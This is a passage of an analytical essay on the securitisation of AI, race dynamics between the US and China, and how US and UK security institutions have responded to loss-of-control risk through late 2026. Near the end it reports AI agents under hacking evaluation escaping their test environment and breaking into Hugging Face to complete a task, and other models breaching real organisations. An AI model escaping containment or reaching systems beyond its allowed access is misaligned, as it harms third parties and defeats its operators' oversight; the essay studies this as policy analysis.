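Leicht listed five drawbacks of securitisation. It would weaken oversight, because officials could dismiss outside experts as ignorant of secret capabilities and could withhold important decisions from the public. It would be irreversible once information was classified and companies depended on defence contracts. It would restrict other countries' access to advanced AI, which might lead to armed conflict before anyone had gained a decisive advantage. It might damage the American AI industry. It could also make AI less safe, because a military race might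 lead developers to cut more corners than a commercial one.

These harms are not equally certain, and not everyone would consider all of them harms. The internet and satellite navigation both began as Pentagon projects and later became part of civilian life, so securitisation is not always permanent. A safety researcher who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome some damage to the industry. The loss of oversight is harder to dismiss, because researchers who engage rely on being able to correct officials who misuse their arguments, and they can't correct a decision they aren't allowed to know about.

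### A threat to the nation or to humanity

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, helps explain why the wording of a warning might matter. They held that an issue becomes securitised only when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and an audience agrees. The size of the danger does not determine whether this happens. Road accidents killed about fourteen times as many Americans in 2001 as the attacks of 11 September did, but only the attacks led to wars and mass surveillance.

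The thing under threat is usually a state, but it can be all of humanity, which theorists call macrosecuritisation. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied why attempts at this so often fail. According to his dissertation abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he found that success depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. They have room to act together when they see a danger chiefly as a threat to humanity, but if each sees it as a matter of national survival, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and they put their own power first.

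Critics of Aschenbrenner have used this finding against *Situational Awareness*. By one count, the essays mention national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to the race with China and only one clearly refers to a danger AI poses to everyone. A word count is a crude measure, since Aschenbrenner also wrote at length about keeping superintelligence under control. The critics have a stronger point about his plan to use part of the American lead for safety. To get the money and secrecy for the project, its supporters would have to convince the government that falling behind China would be intolerable, which would make it harder to argue for slowing down later.

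Sears based his finding on three detailed case studies and a wider set of ten threats. The case studies were the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The wider set included damage to the ozone layer, where states did act. AI was still an open case when he finished, so only two of the detailed studies had a known outcome.

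The Biological Weapons Convention also fits the theory imperfectly. National interest helped to produce restraint in 1969, when the United States gave up its biological weapons partly because it already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union then signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, so the agreement between great powers was partly a sham.

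Another difficulty is that governments that already fear each other will tend to describe any powerful technology as a national threat and also to fail at cooperation, so the rivalry could be causing both. Sears named three influences on which framing wins: how stable the distribution of power is, how powerful the domestic groups promoting each framing are, and what political leaders believe about the threat. Researchers can hope to change leaders' beliefs, and perhaps the power of the domestic groups, but they can do little about the distribution of power. The finding is a good reason to avoid describing AI only as a contest between nations, but it does not show that a few essays can decide how governments see it.

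Doubt about the danger also helps the national framing. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Matthew Rendall uses the history of the atomic bomb to extend Sears's work. He notes that when scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity at all. Loss of control is at least as disputed today, whereas few in Washington doubt that China is a rival. An official who hears about both can act on the rivalry while waiting for experts to agree on the risk of losing control.

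Public discussion of AI already mixes the two framings. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, technical bodies and the media, distinguishes talk of threats, which names adversaries and justifies exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which favours prevention through ordinary regulation. The study also finds a tension between presenting AI as a national danger and as a danger to humanity. Twenty-five statements are too few to show which kind of talk is prevailing, but they suggest that researchers who engage would be joining an existing dispute.

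Speaking for humanity also has dangers, because a government that claims to be protecting everyone may feel entitled to do more than one that is only protecting itself. It could bomb a foreign data centre, for example, and justify the attack as protecting the world. Sears proposed in 2020 that governments adopt "existential security", a policy aimed at humanity's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, called this one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but asked in their subtitle whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

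### Choosing what to securitise

One response to these worries accepts that AI has become a security matter, probably for good, but holds that officials can still choose which parts of it to treat as threats. They might worry about sudden jumps in capability, AI in weapons systems, or the public release of models that anyone could misuse, without treating every improvement in AI, or every chip and researcher behind it, as a move in a war.

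When DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that anyone could download, Americans mostly discussed the fact that the company was Chinese, which suggested that the remedy was to develop AI faster and sell China fewer chips. If they had focused on the unrestricted release of powerful models, they might have started work on a rule that applied equally to American companies and that China could also adopt.

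Nuclear weapons offer some precedent, because they remained central to national security while officials' views of what they could do with them changed a great deal. American officials seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953 but hardly did so in the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the change to a taboo that developed in between. But this change took decades, and some researchers expect AGI by the early 2030s. AI's military uses are also harder to separate from its civilian ones, because the same model may write a company's software and plan a cyberattack.

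A related objection concerns how researchers write. One admirer of *Superintelligence Strategy* praised Hendrycks and his co-authors for discussing strikes on data centres so openly, but complained that they, like Aschenbrenner, kept presenting what they wanted to happen as inevitable. Hendrycks and Khoja's later statement that national security establishments "will be aware of the stakes" has the same tone. If officials believe that rivals will inevitably threaten one another's data centres, they have little reason to look for an arrangement without such threats. Researchers can fix this fairly easily by giving a probability, naming what would change it, and keeping forecasts separate from recommendations. Their writing would lose some rhetorical force, which may be why so few do it.

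### Whether rivals would race anyway

Defenders of engagement can reply that China's interest in powerful AI does not depend on what American researchers publish. If AI can find submarines or disable an enemy's networks, every great power will want it. Kokotajlo said much the same about AI companies, which he thought would find other excuses to race.

This is probably true of what rivals want, but what they do also depends on what they expect others to do. A government that would prefer to stay out of a race may enter one if it thinks its opponent has already started. It judges this partly from what the opponent's officials, companies and advisers say in public. Amodei, for instance, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies might turn military superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", which a reader in Beijing or Moscow would connect with the collapse of the Soviet Union that year.

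Another reply is that some engagement discourages racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors told officials that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage, which makes the bid less attractive. But the threat deters only if the rival takes superintelligence seriously enough to carry it out. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubted that states would start a war over superintelligence at present, because policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction and could hardly imagine attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. They thought an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

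Deterrence by sabotage therefore requires both governments to believe that AI could give one of them a decisive advantage. Anyone who promotes it has to spread the belief that makes a race attractive, and rely on fear of attack to deter governments from racing. If officials accept the belief but think they can hide or defend their data centres, the warning will have made a race more likely.

Defenders also point out that outsiders can contest a public argument but not a classified one. If the prize view is going to circulate, they would rather it did so where critics could attack it. *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both attracted detailed criticism.

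Criticism does not always arrive in time or reach everyone who read the original argument. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford published one of the fullest replies to Aschenbrenner in December 2024, a month after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its Manhattan Project for AGI. Foreign governments can also read public arguments, and may miss the rebuttals. Openness is an advantage of engagement over private briefings, but less of one over silence, unless somebody else would be making the case in secret.

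### Whether the talk reached Beijing

If talk of a race helps to cause one, we should eventually see its effects in China. Rendall and colleagues saw few signs of them by the autumn of 2026. They did not find the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they thought China was not obviously talking or acting in public as though it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance had been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. They added that Washington had not consistently acted as though it were racing either, since it had loosened its controls on advanced chips.

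Rendall and colleagues relied mostly on other analysts, many of them Western, and wrote about China's general posture. They did not trace how Chinese officials or scholars responded to particular American statements, such as the Commission's recommendation, so their evidence can't show whether Beijing ignored the talk, dismissed it as bluster, or responded in ways outsiders have yet to see. They also cited an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

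China released its five-year plan sixteen months after the Commission's recommendation, and the plan promised only to explore paths towards general AI. This suggests that if American race talk alarmed Chinese planners, it had little effect on what they published. China may still have reacted in secret or may react later, and Rendall and colleagues warned that it might feel compelled to race if the American story took hold.

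Even clear evidence of a Chinese response would be hard to interpret. The United States restricted China's supply of advanced chips in 2022, which gave China a strong reason to build its own industry regardless of any essay. A better test would compare what Chinese military and technical journals wrote about AGI before and after prominent American statements, and check whether they cited those statements. If they cited the chip controls instead, that would suggest the controls had mattered more than the statements.

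For now, China is not visibly racing, which supports both sides of the argument. Several years of American talk have not obviously prompted it to race, so a few more briefings may do little harm. But if China is not racing, careless talk could still prompt it to start.

### Telling officials that the prize cannot be safely held

Researchers can speak about decisive advantage without endorsing a race for it, by telling officials that a state could not safely win or keep such an advantage. Katzke and Futerman developed this argument most fully in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They granted the hawks' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, then argued that racing is a terrible idea if those assumptions are true.

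The first danger Katzke and Futerman identified is war, because a rival that understood what superintelligence could do might attack before a project to build it was finished. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they thought such a project would be hard to hide. If spies can get in, the rival can steal the work and keep up, but if they can't, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman noted that in one war game about an AI race, the players who fell behind regularly went to war. This is only suggestive, because the players were not real governments and did not face the losses of a real war.

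A state that avoided war might then lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely this is in general, but argued that the hawks' own assumption makes it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that can defeat every other army can also defeat its owner's army. It would be more likely because a lasting lead requires AI to improve extremely fast. If progress were slow, rivals would notice the danger and either catch up or interfere. Rapid progress leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and a race takes resources away from that work.

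Finally, a superintelligence that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people who commanded it. They could use that power against their fellow citizens as easily as against foreigners. Katzke and Futerman concluded that an American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could end it at home. This part of the argument is probably the least likely to persuade officials, because the people who would hold the power may not see it as a danger.

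Katzke and Futerman also gave an example of how a frightened government might still decide to race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead because the risk is lower.

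Either of two changes to these numbers would reverse the decision. If the government also sees a 15 per cent chance that its project will provoke a disastrous war, and the two dangers are independent, its total risk from going ahead is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, which makes racing the worse choice. Racing is also worse if inspections reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, even with no risk of war. But if an essay convinces Washington that China is certainly racing, the 20 per cent rises towards 100, and almost any risk from going ahead then looks acceptable.

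This is why Katzke and Futerman described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They illustrated the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

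These payoffs determine how much a state must trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to its rival holding back, and *W* the payoff it expects from racing alone. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth *Wq* + (1 − *q*). If *W* is below 10, holding back is better when *q* is greater than 1 ÷ (11 − *W*).

| Expected payoff from racing alone (*W*) | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
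|---|---|
| 2 | 11 per cent |
| 7 | 25 per cent |
| 9 | 50 per cent |
| 9.5 | 67 per cent |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

With Katzke and Futerman's figure of 2, a state needs only 11 per cent confidence, which supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect. But an official who thinks the winner would dominate the world safely might put *W* at 12, and so would race against even the most trustworthy rival. The dispute about the prize is therefore about how high *W* should be. Researchers raise officials' estimates of it when they describe the advantage without its dangers, and lower them when they explain why nobody could hold the prize safely.

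Katzke and Futerman were also optimistic about *q*. They drew on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Otherwise inspectors see either too little to confirm compliance or so much that they learn other secrets. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

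That looks less safe now than it did in 2024. Rendall and colleagues thought AI coding agents, which companies use every day, might already be producing the early stages of an intelligence explosion. If superintelligence grows out of ordinary commercial tools, inspectors will struggle to tell where the forbidden project begins. Better algorithms may also allow developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, as both papers acknowledge.

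Rendall and colleagues used a similar argument about the prize. They warned that a country that races might lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They also argued that a government that learns how to keep AI under control has reason to share the method without waiting for a treaty, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about its coded locks for nuclear weapons. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argued that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The agreement among these papers is not wholly independent, since the philosopher Leonard Dung contributed to both 2026 papers.

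Arguing that no one can safely hold superintelligence also has risks. An official who accepts that a rival's superintelligence would endanger everyone has a reason to sabotage it, and may use the argument to justify a strike. Some officials may remember that superintelligence is decisive and forget that it can't be safely held. Researchers could avoid both problems by arguing, as Weisiger does, that the military advantage is much smaller than it looks, but only if they believe it. And an official who thinks that superintelligence is only moderately powerful may see little need to worry about losing control of it.

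The case for this kind of engagement still depends on the second premise, because it assumes that nobody else will tell officials why the prize is unsafe. It also depends on the fourth, but that premise is easier to satisfy here because a researcher who succeeds makes officials less likely to adopt the prize view. It replaces the third premise, that officials will remember a warning attached to the prize, with the more demanding premise that they will accept an argument that the prize is a trap.

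The argument doesn't need its first premise, because researchers who make a race less likely do some good even if a race was never certain. But speaking is still riskier with officials who have never considered decisive advantage, because the researcher has to introduce the idea before disputing it.

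## Has loss of control become a priority for security institutions?

If engagement works as its defenders hope, it should eventually affect the orders governments issue, the programmes they fund and the systems they buy. By December 2026 the United States and Britain had made enough of these decisions to check whether it has had this effect.

### What would count

A security institution changes its priorities when it commits something it could have used for another purpose, such as a legal mandate, money, staff, a revision of military doctrine, or a procurement rule that excludes systems their operators can't reliably stop. Speeches and hearings don't count because nobody has to give anything up for them, and renaming an office counts only if its work changes too.

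The commitment also has to be about loss of control. Armed forces worry about spies who steal AI models, terrorists who misuse them and software that fails in combat. They could solve all three problems and still be unprepared for an AI system that resists correction. Rules that keep a person in charge of lethal decisions are more relevant to loss of control, but they mainly limit what a commander may delegate to a machine that works as intended.

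If loss of control has become a priority for security institutions, the cause might be engagement, incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, or commercial pressure from companies that sell AI. Dates can rule out some explanations, since an incident in July can't explain a bill drafted in May. The content of a measure helps too, because officials who have just dealt with a break-in tend to write rules about break-ins. Engagement is easiest to trace when we know who briefed a senator or drafted a text. Even then, a researcher may have argued for safety without mentioning decisive advantage, which people who favour silence don't object to.

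### Biden's memorandum and what became of it

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which a former employee of the AI company DeepMind had helped to write. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek developers' consent to test at least two advanced models before release. The institute was to test whether a model could help people hack computers or make biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models that could do these things. An AI system that escaped control would probably need abilities like the last two. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from presidential decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

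This was a real mandate, but Biden also told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and keep the country ahead. If the third premise is right, officials can accept both caution and ambition. No AI system had yet caused an incident serious enough to explain the memorandum. Safety researchers' ideas could plausibly have reached it through the author from DeepMind, although many people work on such a document and the others might have included the same tests.

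The mandate depended on who was president. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had commissioned the memorandum. He left the memorandum itself in place that day, but in June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, converted the institute that ran the tests into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept voluntary testing but told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, without mentioning loss of control.

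The change of government explains this better than anything researchers or AI systems did. Commercial pressure probably contributed, since Lutnick promised that the old standards would no longer hold innovators back.

Some interest in control survived in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which asked DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to lead a programme on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them harder to subvert. This would count as a change in priorities if DARPA put substantial money into the programme, but the plan alone cannot guarantee that funding.

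Biden had wanted the Commerce Department's tests to find out what a model might do by itself, but Pentagon officials also used them to compare America with China. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that the Commerce Department's latest evaluation showed America's lead growing by a few months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

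### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Congress gave the Pentagon a more specific mandate in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 told the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-in-command of each armed service. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, the committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any existing ones, including AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study whether adversaries are pursuing it, and suggest defences.

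One of the committee's six duties comes close to addressing loss of control. The committee's strategy has to include guardrails that preserve human decision-making "to the extent practical", and an assessment of people's ability to override AI by technical or other means. Congress did not explain what the override was for. A commander might need to override a system that picks the wrong target as well as one that resists being switched off. Congress also did not define AGI, as Lawfare, a publication on security law, pointed out.

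The committee must meet at least every three months and publish an unclassified report by 31 January 2027. But section 1535 provides no budget or permanent staff, and the committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027. Its members are senior enough to change what the Pentagon does, though they must also run the armed services.

There is better evidence of outside influence here than for any other American change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, says in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* that it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the provision. Advocacy groups like to claim credit, but ARI did so selectively, which makes its claim about the committee more believable. It said that it had directly advocated another section, on security standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys, and had helped a third survive negotiations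 between the two chambers, but it claimed no part in two other sections that it liked.

The dates also fit. Jim Mitre testified about AGI in March 2025 to the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, which Mike Rounds chairs. On 31 July Rounds introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same April deadline. The agent incidents of 2026 came too late to have prompted the bill. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 may have contributed, since it had reminded Congress that a rival could surprise the United States.

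It is harder to establish whether ARI's work was engagement in the full sense. The group wrote that the committee would watch adversaries' progress towards AGI, keep the United States from falling behind, and manage the risks. These aims combine competition with caution, but ARI did not say whether it had told lawmakers that AGI could bring a decisive advantage.

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, soon tried to narrow the committee's attention to competition with China. On 3 March 2026 he wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to suggest six subjects for the committee to study. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026), from the senator's office, gives the letter in full, and all six subjects concern China. Banks asked whether AI that does AI research could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other", how China might sabotage American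 projects, and how to detect its secret data centres. He also asked how Chinese officials think about the risks of AGI, but not what the Pentagon would do if it lost control of an American system.

Banks had thus adopted the idea of decisive advantage in nearly the words that safety researchers use, but left out the human override that Congress had just put into law. Advocates of silence fear this outcome. Unlike the statute, though, his letter doesn't bind the committee. In June, a similar proposal, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee, called for a dedicated cell in the Pentagon to monitor and report on the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI.

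It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. It was still "nascent" in early March, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline for setting up the committee. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) described the Pentagon's work on AI at length but did not mention the committee, AGI or loss of control. The omission suggests that these subjects were not among his top priorities, but it doesn't prove that the committee was idle, because he was there to report on his own office.

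### What the Pentagon paid for

On 12 January 2026, Hegseth announced the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI faster (Machi, 2026, *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy*). The strategy's remark about "imperfect alignment" could have been mere rhetoric, but Hegseth also added procurement rules, which were more than rhetoric. He wanted the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to put terms permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. These rules meet the test of a changed priority, but they favour speed and fewer restrictions. A supplier that wanted six months to check whether a new model could be controlled would struggle to meet the 30-day target.

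In his May statement, Stanley explained the strategy by pointing to the Pentagon's experience with Project Maven, which has used AI to find targets in drone footage since 2017, and to the large sums private investors were spending. His office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. Military demand and commercial supply are enough to explain both the strategy and the faster contracting.

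The rule on lawful use soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was already using. The company refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The campaign group Common Cause argued in its *Congressional Oversight Letter re DOD AI* (2026) that Anthropic was only asking the Pentagon to follow its own Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The letter said the directive requires "meaningful human control", but the directive's actual wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", leaves commanders more discretion.

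The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk and barred its staff and contractors from using the company's products. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks, according to tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija*, a Croatian report. Google had reportedly accepted use for any lawful government purpose. In a letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) counted eight companies and complained that the Pentagon had revealed almost nothing about the terms. Outsiders can't check whether the contracts contain rules about testing or shutdown.

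Neither of Anthropic's limits was about loss of control. An autonomous weapon that reliably attacks what its commander wants attacked is under control, even if it is objectionable for other reasons. But the dispute shows that when a company founded by safety researchers tried to use its position as a supplier to restrict a defence ministry, the ministry found other suppliers. Commercial pressure worked against restrictions in this case because rivals could win business by accepting terms that Anthropic had refused.

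The Pentagon is also acquiring more systems that could get out of control. By May its staff had created over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, on a platform called GenAI.mil. Most of them probably do office work such as looking up regulations, so one that misbehaved would usually be more embarrassing than dangerous. But Stanley's office was developing systems closer to combat, including swarms of semi-autonomous drones and a network of agents to help commanders plan operations.

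The Pentagon's budget request reflects the same priorities. It would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027. When Senator Joni Ernst asked whether Directive 3000.09 had kept pace, Michael said that it "absolutely needs updating", citing what adversaries could do and what American forces had learnt in Iran. He expected different rules for different levels of risk, so the update may not simply loosen the directive. But he described the revision of doctrine as a response to enemies and new technology, and did not mention AI that disobeys.

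MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that the administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Stanley planned military data centres of more than 100 megawatts that could train the "largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data, but named no sum for keeping those models under control. If Congress provides the money, the Pentagon will begin to build advanced AI as well as buy it.

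Congress did order some checks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) summarises a provision for a team, led by Stanley's office, to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028. ARI said it had helped to save this provision. The team's standards for testing and approval resemble the traditional safety engineering that Khlaaf and Myers West want to see more of. Those standards could include tests for loss of control, but the team could do its job without such tests.

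### Britain

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also gave it a team on criminal misuse, to be run with the Home Office. Judging by his list, the institute might have been about to stop working on loss of control.

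The UK's AI Security Institute has expanded its work on loss of control, committing both money and staff. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining money and computing power. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions. The fund started at £15 million, with contributions from companies and Canada's AI safety institute, and has since grown.

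The institute works with defence and intelligence agencies, but it belongs to the science and technology department, so it is not a security institution in the sense used here. Neither is the American centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. In both countries the government's main experts on dangerous AI abilities are civilians, who can advise a defence ministry but can't tell it what to buy.

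Researchers clearly caused Britain's work on loss of control, because the government hired them to do it. Jade Leung, who in 2018 knew of no case in which a security institution had absorbed a story about long-term risk, became the institute's chief technology officer and later the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her career supports engagement by researchers who join the government and build expertise there. But people at the institute could justify tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves by pointing to what the systems can do, without having to tell ministers that the first state to build AGI would dominate the others. Their success is therefore at least as encouraging for someone who wants to warn about loss of control and keep silent about decisive advantage.

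In his annual speech on threats to Britain on 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of the security service MI5, said the service also had to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood film plots and that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He expected MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking hard about what these risks might require of them.

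McCallum announced no new unit, budget or power, so the speech fails the test. It is still better evidence for the third premise than anything comparable from the Pentagon, because he described loss of control much as researchers do and did not turn it into a reason to beat China. He also spoke nine months before the incidents of summer 2026. He mentioned the institute and may have got the idea through it, but he did not say where he got it.

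### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian report, said that they used what they found there to complete a task they could not otherwise solve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company only worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

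The Hugging Face attack was a limited loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' intent, and the operators did not know for a week. OpenAI then contained the agents. The attack gave officials who had thought of loss of control as science fiction a real example, with a victim and a technical report.

Most of the changes described so far came before the incidents, so the incidents can't have caused them. These include Biden's memorandum, the steering committee, the British research fund and McCallum's speech. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence act would create a programme for the Pentagon to report and analyse incidents involving its AI systems. This proposal also came first, although it may look like a direct response. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* described the programme when the bill was released on 26 May, before the attack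 on Hugging Face and before Anthropic had disclosed anything. The House passed the bill with the programme in it on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

If the programme becomes law, the Pentagon will have to find out when its agents misbehave, which is a necessary step towards controlling them. The same draft called for a framework to approve and deploy new AI models faster. It is unclear who proposed the reporting programme. Cybersecurity officials already run similar schemes for software flaws, so its drafters may simply have extended a familiar practice.

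The White House responded quickly to the incidents, and by 5 August it was working with AI companies on confidential safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as ad hoc, and the companies suggested measures that would preserve their federal contracts. The incidents had therefore produced some response five weeks before the public warnings of September, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for slower development. The companies' interest in their contracts also shows that commercial pressure can favour safety measures, as long as the measures cost less than losing the customer.

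On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public agreement that calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how models behave. It is voluntary and appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them.

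On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company was to hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring the alignment of its models, so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls were to follow by 31 January 2027.

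The phrase about unexpected access fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, and it's hard to imagine the White House choosing it a year earlier. Incidents therefore explain the timing of the accord and much of its content. Researchers may have supplied the remedies, since they had recommended external audits for years and officials who need a plan quickly will use an existing one. Hendrycks hoped officials would do this when he said he wanted something lying around. But the plan they adopted was ordinary auditing, which someone can recommend without mentioning decisive advantage.

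The accord also places its duties on companies, and does not oblige the Pentagon to test its own agents or to refuse a model that fails an audit. The Pentagon's public position had hardly moved after the incidents. On 23 September Stanley rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", although he conceded that any technology brings risks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He added that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, warned that a runaway AI could threaten the Pentagon as it could any other organisation. He said the Pentagon was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided responsibility for this one.

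That might change with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Michael, from the Pentagon. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures, and recommend better ways to respond. The review gives senior security officials a formal reason to study incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

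But Trump defined the Force's main task as keeping America in the lead. Clayton argued that being first would make the risks easier to deal with. Aschenbrenner similarly sees a lead as the main safety measure, although Clayton may not have got the idea from him. The Force has no announced role in enforcing the accord, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The Force should report around the beginning of February 2027, within days of the steering committee's deadline. If both reports discuss only China and faster adoption, that will be strong evidence that the concern about control has not lasted.

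Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, changed only vocabulary. It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The order could make loss of control harder to discuss, because officials may think a researcher's warning about superintelligence refers to the AI software they already use, such as a program that drafts letters.

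Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 defence act by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that its leaders had agreed to attach three bills restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Support for the bills had grown in November, after a scandal about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Here too Congress was responding to an incident, but one that concerned a rival rather than AI escaping control. The final text had not yet been published, so the fate of the incident-reporting programme was unknown.

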